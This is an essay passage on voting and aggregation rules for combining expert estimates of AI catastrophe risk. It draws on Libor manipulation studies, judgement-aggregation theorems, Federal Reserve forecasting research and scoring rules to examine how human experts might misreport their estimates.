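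Nuclear regulators have nevertheless had reasons to use the geometric mean. In 2005, the NRC was collecting expert estimates of how often reactors would lose their coolant. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, defended the decision to combine them with a geometric mean. In Brothers's example, five experts put a frequency at about one in a million and a sixth puts it at 100 in a million. The mean is about 17.5 in a million, while the geometric mean is 2.2 in a million, much closer to the majority. If the sixth expert instead says one in 100 million, the geometric mean falls to about half the majority's figure, while the mean stays close to that figure.

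Brothers preferred the geometric mean because most of the outliers in the coolant study were high, and argued that one individual should not govern the combined judgement. This is reasonable if the outlier is wrong, and Brothers admitted that the method saves "needless costs" only in that case. A regulator that picks the geometric mean because the outliers are high is already assuming that they are too high.

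Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* describes a 1907 paper in which Galton, a statistician, argued for the median. He wanted each member of a jury assessing damages, or of a committee deciding how much money to grant, to have equal authority. He pointed out that any figure other than the median would be too high for a majority or too low for a majority. The average, he wrote, "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a line Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*.

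Galton's argument works best when the members are settling on a sum they can all accept, but the probability of a catastrophe does not depend on what the majority will accept. On the example panel, the median stays at 0.02 per cent whether the seventh expert invented the 5 per cent estimate or found a serious fault. The median removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it also prevents an honest expert from conveying how serious the danger is.

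Another limitation of all the rules in the table is that the result always lies between the lowest and highest estimates. In an example Brothers cites, a forecaster starts with no view on whether it will rain, then hears from ten experts who each have independent evidence and each say 55 per cent. Together, their evidence justifies a probability of nearly 90 per cent, but every rule in the table would give 55. Experts on AI risk mostly read the same research, so their evidence is far from independent. But if several had found separate faults in a system, even the highest of their estimates might be too low. A formula that multiplied their evidence together could allow for that, but it would also let any one of them move the result a long way by exaggerating.

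### Does trimming help? The evidence from Libor

Trimming seems like a natural compromise because it discards the extremes but still uses several opinions. It was used for decades to calculate Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Loans and other contracts worth more than $300 trillion depended on Libor, according to Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman's *A Mechanism for LIBOR* (2017). Regulators had phased it out by 2024, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025).

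Every working day, each bank on a panel reported the rate at which it could borrow. On a panel of 16 banks, the calculation dropped the four highest quotes and the four lowest, then averaged the middle eight. A bank could still shift the average by submitting an extreme quote, even though the calculation discarded it, because doing so could move another bank's quote into the middle eight.

A bank could move the average even when its own quote was discarded. Suppose 16 banks submit quotes from 4.01 to 4.16 per cent in steps of 0.01. The calculation discards the four highest and four lowest quotes and averages the rest, which gives 4.085 per cent. If the bank at 4.01 quotes 4.20 instead, its quote is still discarded, but now as one of the four highest. The quote of 4.13 therefore enters the average, the quote of 4.05 drops out, and the average rises to 4.095 per cent.

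The rate has risen by (4.13 − 4.05)/8 = 0.01 percentage points, or one *basis point*. In general, the change equals the gap between the quote that enters the average and the quote that leaves it, divided by the number of quotes averaged. The bank would have had the same effect by quoting 4.13 or 40 per cent, so trimming limits the reward for exaggeration without removing it.

A false Libor quote that was discarded for being at the top or bottom of the range could still affect the rate, unless the bank's honest quote would have been discarded at the same end. Even the official inquiry commissioned by the British government, the Wheatley Review (2012), was not clear on this. It gave the example of a false quote that did not affect the rate because it was at the top or bottom of the range and was "therefore discarded".

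The trimmed mean rewards exaggeration because it averages the estimates that remain after the decision-maker drops the highest and lowest. On the example panel, the expert who believes 0.05 per cent can report 5 per cent and raise the trimmed mean from 0.021 to 0.029 per cent. If the decision-maker instead takes the highest remaining estimate, the result is the second-highest of the original estimates, and this rule is strategy-proof.

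### How much could the banks move the rate?

Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, measured how much the banks could move the rates by changing their quotes. They collected every bank's daily quotes from January 2005 to June 2012 for three rates on three-month loans: Australian-dollar Libor, US-dollar Libor and Euribor, a similar benchmark for the euro. For each day, they raised the lowest quote to match the highest and recalculated the rate. They repeated this with the two lowest quotes and then the three lowest, to represent banks working together. They also tried other ways of combining the quotes.

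The table gives the average change in basis points. The panel sizes are those of June 2012.

| Benchmark and panel size | Rule | One bank | Two banks | Three banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian-dollar Libor, 7 | Mean | 1.46 | 2.47 | 3.28 |
| Australian-dollar Libor, 7 | Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 2.42 | 3.47 |
| Australian-dollar Libor, 7 | Median | 0.98 | 2.13 | 3.82 |
| US-dollar Libor, 18 | Mean | 0.74 | 1.34 | 1.88 |
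| US-dollar Libor, 18 | Trimmed mean | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| US-dollar Libor, 18 | Median | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Euribor, 43 | Mean | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Euribor, 43 | Trimmed mean | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Euribor, 43 | Median | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Even these small changes could be worth a lot of money. In September 2008, Deutsche Bank calculated that it could gain or lose €68 million for each basis point. At that rate, the 0.45 basis points that one bank could add to US-dollar Libor would have been worth about €30 million.

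On the two larger panels, the median did best throughout. Compared with the trimmed mean, it cut the effect a single bank could have on US-dollar Libor by about 40 per cent and halved the effect on Euribor. Eisl and colleagues also tried publishing one of the untrimmed quotes at random. The average effect was about the same as with the trimmed mean, but it was less predictable.

The median can fail on a small panel. When three banks on the Australian-dollar panel acted together, the median moved further than either kind of mean. The median of seven quotes is the fourth-lowest, so if the three lowest quotes rise to match the highest, the median equals the highest quote too. On a panel of 18, three banks could move the median only a few places up the list.

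Larger panels reduced the effect under every rule. The benchmarks also differed in other ways, so panel size may not explain the whole difference. Libor banks reported their own borrowing costs, whereas Euribor banks estimated the rate for a typical first-class bank, and Euribor dropped only about 15 per cent of the quotes at each end. But the Euribor quotes had the widest average range, almost 16 basis points against about 12 for the other two, which should have made Euribor easier to move. Euribor was still the hardest to move, which is good evidence that panel size mattered.

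A larger AI panel would reduce each expert's influence in the same way under the median and the trimmed mean, but not under the worst-case rule.

Disagreement between the banks made manipulation more effective, because replacing one honest quote with its neighbour makes a bigger difference when the quotes lie far apart. Before July 2007, three banks acting together could have moved US-dollar Libor by an average of 0.16 basis points. From then on, as the financial crisis pushed the quotes apart, they could have moved it by 2.15 basis points.

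Estimates of AI risk are much further apart than bank quotes were. If the expert with the lowest estimate on the example panel raises it from 0.001 per cent to 0.08 per cent, matching the highest, the trimmed mean nearly doubles, from 0.021 to 0.040 per cent. The median rises from 0.02 to 0.05 per cent, which is the next estimate up. Neither result exceeds the tolerance limit, but on a small panel with widely spread estimates, even the median can move a good deal when one expert changes their estimate.

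### Telling manipulation from honest judgement

Eisl and colleagues measured what banks could have done, and doubted that the quotes alone could show what any bank did. Most Libor banks were in the averaged group on only about half the days, and they often moved from one end of the list to the other, so an honest change looked the same as a dishonest one. Investigators built their cases on emails and phone calls between traders and the people who submitted the quotes. Coulter and colleagues report that regulators had imposed more than $9 billion in fines by early 2017.

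Snider and Youle, whose research Coulter and colleagues describe, found some statistical evidence of manipulation across the Libor panel as a whole. They reasoned that a bank gains nothing by going far beyond the point where the calculation starts discarding quotes, so manipulated quotes should cluster around the cut-offs. The quotes did cluster there. An advocate who submits 0.11 per cent against a limit of 0.1 per cent is following the same logic. Such clustering would be harder to detect on a panel that judges one AI system, because it would produce only a handful of estimates, whereas Libor produced thousands of quotes.

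Even with the emails, courts struggled to separate dishonesty from permissible judgement. In 2015, a jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, of manipulating Libor. The UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* records that Hayes was sentenced to 14 years, reduced to 11 on appeal. On 23 July 2025, the court quashed his conviction and that of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader accused of manipulating Euribor.

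5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025) explains that the trial judges told the juries to treat any quote influenced by trading interests as automatically not genuine. The Supreme Court held that whether a quote was genuine was a question of fact for the juries to decide. A regulator that assumed every advocate's high estimate or every developer's low estimate was insincere would be making a similar mistake.

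The Libor evidence shows how well each rule withstands extreme quotes, but it doesn't test strategy-proofness as Moulin defined it. A bank with single-peaked preferences would have wanted the published rate to match its own honest quote, but the traders wanted a higher or lower rate, depending on their contracts. Even under the median, a bank that wants a higher rate can gain by overstating its quote, which is why the median's figures in the table are above zero.

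## What if the participants care about the verdict more than the truth?

An AI safety decision could attract people like the Libor traders, who wanted a profitable rate rather than an accurate one. An advocate may want a system rejected, or a developer's ally may want it accepted, regardless of whether the group's number matches what they believe. Moulin's theorem doesn't cover people who care only about the verdict in this way.

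Participants may also sit on the body that decides which estimates to admit. That decision usually depends on several linked questions, such as whether the expert is competent and whether the evidence is good enough, and the links give members new ways to influence the outcome by voting falsely. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) worked out which voting rules allow this.

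### A vote on one dissenter

Suppose the regulator appoints three judges to decide whether to add the seventh expert's estimate of 0.4 per cent to the example panel. They consider three propositions:

- *a*: the dissenter is competent.
- *b*: the evidence for the estimate is adequate.
- *c*: the panel should admit the estimate.

Under the regulator's rules, *c* is true if and only if *a* and *b* are both true. The judges disagree in the same pattern as the university committee in Dietrich and List's example, where a candidate deserves tenure only if they are good at both teaching and research.

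| | *a*: competent | *b*: adequate evidence | *c*: admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority is not. It finds the dissenter competent and the evidence adequate, yet refuses to admit the estimate.

The judges could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the reasons, *a* and *b*, and letting the regulator's rule settle *c*. They would then admit the estimate, and the AI system would fail. Or they could vote only on the conclusion, *c*. They would then exclude the estimate by two votes to one, and the system would pass. The verdict therefore depends on the voting method, even when every judge's opinions stay the same.

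Suppose the judges vote on the reasons and Judge 3 cares only about keeping the estimate out. If all three vote honestly, the estimate is admitted. If Judge 3 instead votes that the evidence is inadequate, *b* fails by two votes to one and the estimate stays out. Judge 2 could also keep it out by voting falsely that the dissenter is incompetent. Neither judge risks anything, because a vote against *a* or *b* never helps the estimate get in. When the judges vote only on the conclusion, neither has a reason to lie, since each can vote directly against admission.

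Voting on the reasons has advantages if the judges are honest. Suppose each judge has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each reason, and their errors are independent. If the dissenter's estimate deserves admission, a vote on the reasons admits it 61 per cent of the time, and a vote on the conclusion does so just under half the time. If the dissenter is competent but the evidence is inadequate, a vote on the reasons wrongly admits the estimate 17 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a vote on the conclusion. A regulator who mainly fears losing a real warning would therefore prefer a vote on the reasons. Voting on the reasons also gives an excluded expert an official finding to contest, which a vote on the conclusion does not.

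### Which rules are immune to false votes?

For Dietrich and List, a rule is *manipulable* if a judge who disagrees with the group about some proposition could bring the group round by submitting judgements the judge does not hold. Whether a rule allows this depends on two properties:

- *Independence*: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the judges' votes on that proposition.
- *Monotonicity*: an extra vote for a proposition never turns its acceptance into rejection.

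By their Theorem 1, a rule that can handle any combination of consistent, complete ballots is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic.

Independence and monotonicity are enough to rule out manipulation. Suppose the group accepts a proposition that you reject. By independence, only your vote on that proposition can affect whether the group accepts it. You have already voted against it, and by monotonicity, switching to a vote in favour cannot defeat it. The same argument applies if the group rejects a proposition you accept.

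Both properties are also necessary. If a rule is not monotonic, an opponent can sometimes defeat a proposition by voting for it. If a rule is not independent, two sets of ballots can produce different results on a proposition even though each judge votes the same way on it in both. If we replace the ballots in one set with those in the other, one judge at a time, the result changes at some step, although that judge's vote on the proposition stays the same. One of the two results goes against that vote, so a judge who sincerely held the ballot that produced that result could gain by submitting the other one.

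Voting on the reasons is not independent, because the group's judgement on *c* depends on the votes about *a* and *b*. Judge 3 opposed *c* throughout, but changed the result on *c* by changing a vote on *b*.

Theorem 2 shows how hard it is to find a better rule that still answers every question. Dietrich and List's rule must handle all consistent, complete ballots, always give consistent and complete answers, and be non-manipulable. It must also be *responsive*, meaning that every proposition that could be either true or false passes on some ballots and fails on others. If the propositions are richly linked, the only rule that meets all these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one judge's ballot always becomes the group's. Propositions are richly linked if a chain of logical steps leads from any one of them to any other, with help from others on the list where necessary. For example,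 *a* leads to *c* with the help of *b* and the regulator's requirement.

The theorem applies to the admission example only if the judges may also reject the requirement of both competence and adequate evidence for admission. If the regulator fixes that requirement in advance, a rule that accepts each proposition only if every judge accepts it treats the judges alike and meets the remaining conditions. All the judges accept *c* exactly when they all accept *a* and all accept *b*, so the results never conflict.

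No lower threshold would work. Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* need *q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ and *q*꜀ votes from *n* judges. Whenever *c* passes, *a* must pass too, and the judges who accept *c* might be the only ones who accept *a*, so *q*꜀ cannot be less than *q*ₐ. But *c* must also pass whenever *a* and *b* do, and their supporters may have as few as *q*ₐ + *q*ᵦ − *n* judges in common. Therefore

*q*ₐ + *q*ᵦ − *n* ≥ *q*꜀ ≥ *q*ₐ,

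which means that *q*ᵦ is at least *n*. By the same argument *q*ₐ is at least *n*, and so is *q*꜀.

Requiring unanimity gives every judge a veto over admission. A developer who wants to keep a dissenter out needs the support of only one judge, while an advocate for the dissenter needs all three. This makes it easy to exclude the lone warning that the worst-case rule is supposed to protect. The regulator cannot fix this simply by accepting whatever at least one judge accepts. If Judges 2 and 3 sat alone under that rule, each reason would pass with one supporter, but admission would fail because neither judge supported it.

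Dietrich and List consider another way out, in which the judges disagree along a single scale. If the judges can line up so that, for each proposition, all its supporters stand together at one end, majority voting on each proposition gives consistent results and is non-manipulable. The three judges cannot line up like this. Judge 1 is the only supporter of admission and would have to stand at one end, with only one neighbor. But Judges 2 and 3 would both have to stand next to Judge 1, because each agrees with Judge 1 about a different reason. Discussion might bring judges closer to such an arrangement, but a regulator cannot count on it.

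Even an independent and monotonic rule protects only against judges who act alone. Botan's 2019 lecture slides, *Computational Social Choice*, give an example of how groups can trade votes. Applied to admission, the example has five judges voting on three high estimates. Three judges each want to admit a different pair, and the other two want to admit none. If everyone votes honestly, each estimate gets only two votes and fails. If the first three judges agree to vote for all three estimates, all three pass. Each of these judges then gets the two estimates they wanted and one they didn't, which they may well prefer to getting none. Groups cannot gain this way under the strategy-proof rules for a single number.

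### Reasons, outcomes and the oil-company owner

Whether a judge will manipulate the vote when given the chance depends on what the judge wants. Dietrich and List call judges *reason-oriented* if they want the group to share their views on *a* and *b*, whatever happens to *c*. Voting on the reasons is strategy-proof for such judges. If Judge 3 is reason-oriented, a false vote on *b* would only make the group wrong, in Judge 3's opinion, about whether the evidence is adequate.

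*Outcome-oriented* judges want the group to share their view on *c* and do not care about the reasons. According to Theorem 5, if all the judges are outcome-oriented and each uses a strategy that never does worse than any other, a vote on the reasons leads to the same decision on *c* as a vote on the conclusion. Judges 2 and 3 would both vote against *a* and *b*, and the estimate would be left out.

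The record would then falsely show that a majority found the dissenter incompetent and the evidence inadequate, although two of the three judges believe the dissenter is competent and two believe the evidence is adequate. A developer could quote those findings the next time the same expert submitted an estimate.

Even outcome-oriented judges want the conclusion to match their own belief. Judge 3 wants to exclude the estimate because Judge 3 thinks the dissenter is incompetent, and would want to admit it if persuaded otherwise. By contrast, Dietrich and List describe an oil-company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but wants the group to deny it, because taxes on emissions will rise if the group accepts it.

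The owner is the true counterpart of a *verdict-driven participant*, someone who wants a particular verdict whatever they believe the probability to be. A verdict-driven ally of the developer might privately think that the dissenter is competent and the evidence strong, and still vote to exclude the estimate. Voting on the conclusion gives outcome-oriented judges no reason to lie, but it does not stop this ally from lying. Even a dictatorship is not strategy-proof for such a person because, as Dietrich and List note, the owner as dictator would still submit the false judgement.

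### No rule can make a verdict-driven estimate both honest and useful

If a participant wants rejection whatever they believe, a rule is strategy-proof for them only if their estimate never changes the verdict. The proof holds the other participants' estimates fixed and takes any two estimates, *x* and *y*, that this participant might submit.

1. Someone who believes *x* must not be able to gain by submitting *y*. So if *y* would lead to rejection, *x* must lead to rejection too.
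2. Someone who believes *y* must not be able to gain by submitting *x*. So if *x* would lead to rejection, *y* must lead to rejection too.
3. Therefore *x* and *y* lead to the same verdict. Since they could be any two estimates, nothing this participant submits can change the verdict.

The converse holds because nobody can gain from an estimate that has no effect. The proof is the same for someone who always wants acceptance. It also covers rules that leave the verdict partly to chance, if "lead to rejection" becomes "make rejection at least this likely". The proof still works when people submit a range or a written explanation instead of a number, if someone with any other belief could have submitted the same thing.

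The worst-case rule would stop rewarding a verdict-driven advocate for submitting 0.11 per cent only if it ignored the advocate's estimate. A regulator who knew which participants were verdict-driven could ignore their estimates, but would lose whatever those participants know. This remedy isn't available if every member of the panel might be verdict-driven. A rule that was strategy-proof for all of them would have to give the same verdict however any one estimate changed. Changing estimates one at a time can turn any set of estimates into any other, so the verdict would be the same whatever the participants submitted.

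More elaborate procedures run into a similar limit. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, consider participants who know facts that the decision-maker doesn't. Suppose each participant's preferences don't depend on the facts, and none of them can prove anything. Any procedure, however many rounds of questions it has, then puts them in the same strategic situation whether the system is safe or dangerous, so the possible outcomes of their best strategies are the same in both cases. In one of the paper's examples, an injury trial, the plaintiff always wants higher compensation and the defendant always wants lower. If neither could produce evidence, no method of questioning them could make the award depend on the damage.

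Hard evidence changes this, because some of it exists only if a claim is true. In Ben-Porath and Lipman's example, someone who can play the piano can prove it by playing, but someone who can't play can't prove that by making random noises, because a pianist could make them too. Similarly, an advocate who has found a fault in an AI system may be able to demonstrate it, while a developer can hardly demonstrate that no fault exists. A demonstration proves that the fault is real whatever the advocate's motives, but it doesn't establish whether the risk is 0.08 or 0.4 per cent, so that number would still depend on someone's unproven claim.

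### Estimates as votes

A verdict-driven participant's estimate shows only which verdict they want, so it is effectively a vote. The *k*-th highest rules already treat estimates as votes on whether the risk exceeds the limit, and averages work in much the same way once participants are willing to submit extreme numbers. The table shows how many members of a panel of seven are needed to force each verdict, whatever the others submit. The tolerance limit is 0.1 per cent, members may submit anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest estimates.

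| Rule | Members needed to force rejection | Members needed to force acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (worst-case rule) | 1 | 7 |
| Mean | 1 | 7 |
| Second highest | 2 | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 6 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 7 | 1 |

An advocate can control the ordinary mean as easily as the worst-case rule. If one of seven estimates is 100 per cent, the average is at least 14 per cent. Capping estimates at 1 per cent would not help, because a single estimate at the cap would still make the average at least 0.14 per cent. The geometric mean gives the same power to an advocate on the other side, because a single estimate of zero makes the result zero.

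The two numbers in each row add up to eight, so a rule that makes rejection harder to force makes acceptance easier to force by the same amount. Only the median treats the two sides equally. If three members always want rejection, three always want acceptance, and the seventh is honest, the two groups cancel out under the median and the honest member's estimate decides the verdict. Under the worst-case rule, the same panel would reject every system.

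None of these rules protects the panel from someone who can choose its members. Even under the median, a person with four reliable allies on a panel of seven can produce either verdict. Botan calls it *control* when someone gets a preferred outcome by adding or deleting participants, which covers both the advocate who recruits extreme experts and the developer who excludes dissenters. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes a related problem, *bribery*, in which someone looks for the smallest number of participants whose judgements would have to change to get a particular result.

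An admission panel does not remove the problem, because its judges may also care more about the verdict than the truth. A judge who wants the AI system rejected will want to admit the seventh expert whatever that expert's merits. If three judges decide *c* by majority vote, people seeking a particular verdict need only two judges on their side, instead of having to compete over seven seats.

### But don't most experts care about the truth?

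The proof assumes that a participant cares only about the verdict. Most experts presumably also care about being right, being honest and keeping a good reputation, and experiments suggest that such motives are strong. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, people rolled a die in private and received more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody could catch an individual lying, yet on average people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This held even when the stakes were 500 times higher.

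The worst-case rule makes the verdict depend on the least scrupulous participant. Suppose one in ten qualified experts is an advocate who cares more about the verdict than the truth. A random panel of seven then has a 52 per cent chance of including at least one advocate, which is enough to force rejection under the worst-case rule. The panel has a 15 per cent chance of including at least the two needed under the second-highest rule, and about a 0.3 per cent chance of including at least the four needed under the median.

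People also lie more readily when a lie looks plausible. Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments in which participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn a high-paying or a low-paying result. When the proportion of high-paying results rose from 10 to 60 per cent, the proportion of people who lied to get more money rose by almost 30 percentage points. The best explanation they found is that people want both to be honest and to seem honest. A false estimate of 0.11 per cent would be unlikely to look dishonest, because sincere experts could easily give the same number. Someone who thinks the lie will prevent a disaster may also feel less guilty than someone who lies for a small sum of money, though these experiments did not test that.

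Kartik and Tercieux (2008) prove in *Implementation with Evidence* that if at least one of three or more participants has a small preference for honesty, a planner can design a procedure that always leads to the right outcome. The result requires that all the participants know the true facts and that, whatever the outcome is, at least two of them prefer a different one. Nobody on an AI panel knows the true probability of catastrophe, so the honest participant has no agreed fact to report.

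### Evidence from the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, offers evidence about experts who care how a decision turns out. Its members also forecast inflation, growth and unemployment. The governors in Washington and the president of the New York Federal Reserve Bank always vote, while the other eleven regional bank presidents share four votes in rotation. A member who wants higher rates can support the case for them by forecasting high inflation.

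*Do FOMC Members Herd?* (Rülke and Tillmann, 2010) tested whether members exaggerated their forecasts from 1992 to 1998. If members report what they really expect, forecasts above the committee's average should turn out too high about half the time, and forecasts below it should turn out too low about half the time. If members exaggerate their differences from the average, both proportions will exceed half. For inflation, the combined proportion was 0.64 among non-voters and 0.57 among voters, and only the non-voters' figure was clearly above 0.5. Growth forecasts showed no such pattern, and unemployment forecasts showed little of it. *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC* (Tillmann, 2011) found that non-voters who favoured higher rates overpredicted inflation relative to the average, while those who favoured lower rates underpredicted it. Members without a vote seem to have used their forecasts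 to influence the decision.

The 2010 paper's non-voting group evidently includes presidents who could vote at the time, so part of the difference it reports may be between presidents and governors. Only seven regional presidents lack a vote at any one time, so seven years with three sets of forecasts a year could provide at most 147 inflation forecasts from non-voters, but the group has 214. *Regional, Individual and Political Determinants of FOMC Members' Key Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2018) offers a better comparison because it compares presidents with one another. It found that when unemployment was high in their own districts, presidents forecast lower inflation and higher unemployment for the country. This tendency was stronger among presidents without a vote and in the year before a president's election.

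A forecast that supports a member's preferred policy can also be sincere. Schultefrankenfeld (2017), in *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC*, found that members who voted for higher rates than the majority also forecast higher inflation, but expecting inflation is a good reason to want higher rates. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, found that the inflation members had lived through helped to predict both their votes and their differing forecasts, perhaps because members who remember high inflation expect more of it. These explanations do not easily account for a stronger bias among presidents without a vote, so the committee's record is moderate evidence that some experts shade their forecasts, though not that they ignore the truth.

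### Exaggeration by people who care about the facts

Most advocates of AI restrictions are probably not verdict-driven in the strict sense either. They want a system rejected because they think it is dangerous, and would accept it if they came to think the risk was negligible. But they may have a reason to exaggerate the risk if they disagree with the regulator about how much is tolerable.

Suppose an expert thinks the tolerance limit should be 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and believes a system's risk is 0.04 per cent. The expert wants the system to fail, but an honest estimate would let it pass. The expert has a reason to exaggerate only if their belief lies between the two limits. Below 0.01 per cent they would be happy for the system to pass, and above 0.1 per cent an honest estimate would block it. If all six original members of the example panel wanted a limit of 0.01 per cent,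 three would have a reason to exaggerate. Similarly, an expert who would tolerate a risk of 1 per cent and believes the risk is 0.4 per cent has a reason to understate it.

These experts care about the facts, but their estimates are also partly votes on how cautious the regulator should be. Letting them argue openly about the limit might reduce the temptation to misreport, but anyone who lost that argument would still have a reason to do it.

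Experts might stop exaggerating if they could see through each other's exaggerations. *Strategic manipulation in judgment aggregation under higher-level reasoning* (Terzopoulou and Endriss, 2021) studies what happens when participants think about each other's strategies. At level 1, a participant assumes that everyone else is honest. At level 2, the participant assumes that everyone else reasons at level 1, and so on. In practice, people seldom go beyond level 3.

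Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that a rule that is strategy-proof at level 1 stays strategy-proof at every higher level. But a rule that rewards lying at level 1 never becomes permanently strategy-proof. If everyone would be honest at some higher level, then a participant who reasons one level further expects the others to report honestly, just as at level 1, and can again gain by lying.

Uncertainty about the other participants can sometimes discourage lying, because a false report might backfire. Terzopoulou and Endriss point out that Dietrich and List's impossibility result can fail for this reason when judges know little about one another's views. Under the worst-case rule, such uncertainty doesn't deter an advocate who cares more about the verdict than the truth, because a higher estimate can never backfire.

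## Can scoring or payment make catastrophe estimates honest?

Few experts care only about the verdict, so a decision-maker could try to make experts lose more than they gain by submitting a dishonest estimate. Forecasting competitions do this with *scoring rules*, which reward or penalise each forecast according to what happens. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters never expect to score better by reporting something they don't believe, and *strictly proper* if they always expect to score worse by doing so.

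The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, is a common example. A forecaster who reports the probability *q* loses (1 − *q*)² points if the event happens and *q*² points if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is *p*, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster's report has no effect on *p*(1 − *p*). The other part, (*q* − *p*)², is zero only when the report is true, so reporting truthfully gives the smallest expected loss. The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. Under that rule, the forecaster loses −ln *q* points if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't.

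### How much does a lie cost?

When both probabilities are close to zero, (*q* − *p*)² is tiny. Someone who believes the probability is 0.1 per cent but reports 1 per cent has exaggerated tenfold, yet expects to lose only 0.000081 extra points under the quadratic rule and about 0.0067 under the logarithmic one. The table shows what various false reports would cost if each point were worth £1 million.

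| Belief (per cent) | Report (per cent) | Expected cost, quadratic rule | Expected cost, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | £81 | £6,700 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | £13 | £2,700 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | £10 | £3,200 |
| 0.08 | 0.11 | £0.09 | £45 |

Under the quadratic rule, an advocate who raises an estimate from 0.08 to 0.11 per cent, enough to change the verdict on the example panel, would pay nine pence. A developer's ally who hides a risk four times the tolerance limit would pay £10. For the advocate's exaggeration to cost £1,000, the decision-maker would have to set the value of a point at about £11 billion under the quadratic rule or £22 million under the logarithmic one. At £22 million a point, an expert who honestly reported 0.08 per cent would owe more than £150 million if the catastrophe happened.

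After human extinction, nobody could collect that debt or reward an expert who had given a warning. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this with asking an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. If the firm can pay the employee only if it survives, the employee does best by reporting no risk. The same happens with the quadratic rule if experts pay their losses only when humanity survives. The expected loss is then (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* is zero, whatever the expert believes. The rule would therefore reward experts for giving the developer the low estimates it wants.

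An advocate whose estimate gets a system blocked also avoids being scored, because nobody can check the estimate against a system that the regulator has kept out of use. Lehmann notes that a proper score still favours the truth when the organiser is unlikely to check the forecast, although the expected penalty for lying shrinks. But that holds only if the chance of a check doesn't depend on the report. Under the worst-case rule, any report above the limit blocks the system, so the chance of a check falls to zero.

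Prestige might motivate experts more than money, but it can also distort their forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that forecasters have a reason to misreport if a place among the top few matters more to them than their score. A forecaster in the middle of the field may gain by gambling on an extreme forecast, since finishing last is no worse than finishing tenth. Organisers could keep the winners' names secret, but would then have to offer more money to replace the lost prestige.

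### Why ranges are harder to score

An expert who believes only that a system's risk lies somewhere between 0.005 and 0.09 per cent can't honestly give a single probability. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no strictly proper score exists for such forecasters. Each report the expert could make has a range of expected scores, one for each probability the expert thinks possible. The paper calls a score proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every one of those probabilities.

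A graph with the true probability of catastrophe on the horizontal axis and the expected score on the vertical shows why this demands too much. Each report has its own straight line. An expert who knows nothing should report "0 to 100 per cent", so the line for that report must never fall below any other. But an expert who believes the probability is exactly 0.02 per cent should report 0.02 per cent, so the line for that report must be at least as high as the know-nothing line at that point. The two lines must therefore meet there. Since both are straight and the know-nothing line never falls below the other, they must be the same line.

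The same argument works for any other probability strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, and for any range. All these reports must earn the same score, so an expert with a precise opinion can claim to know nothing without lowering their score. If they do, a worst-case rule that uses the top of each range would block every system.

Singh and colleagues get around this by having the decision-maker disclose, before the expert reports, how they will turn a range of probabilities into a decision, for example by using the highest one. The expert receives a fixed fee plus a share of whatever the decision-maker gains or loses. An expert who uses the disclosed rule to compare possible reports cannot do better than reporting honestly, because an honest report leads to the decision the expert also considers best.

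This makes the score proper, but not strictly proper. If the decision-maker uses only the top of the range, the expert can report 0.09 per cent instead of 0.005 to 0.09 and earn the same. Singh and colleagues prevent this by having the decision-maker choose a rule at random after receiving the report. Beforehand, the decision-maker discloses only the odds of using various rules. The rule drawn could use any number in the range, so a false value at either end could lead to a worse decision. But a regulator who adopted this method would almost never apply the worst-case rule, because it is one of infinitely many that could be drawn.

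### Would a share of the gains deter an advocate?

Singh and colleagues assume that the forecaster cares only about the score. An expert who also wants a particular verdict will weigh it against the money, but paying the expert a share of the gains can at least involve serious sums. Suppose a system would bring a benefit of £100 million, a catastrophe would be 999 times as bad, and the expert's share is 0.1 per cent. An advocate who believes the risk is 0.08 per cent expects to earn £20,000 if the regulator accepts the system and nothing otherwise. Reporting 0.11 per cent, which is above the 0.1 per cent limit, therefore costs £20,000 rather than nine pence. Some advocates would still pay that to have the system rejected. The cost falls as the advocate's belief approaches the limit, to only £1,000 for someone who believes the risk is 0.099 per cent.

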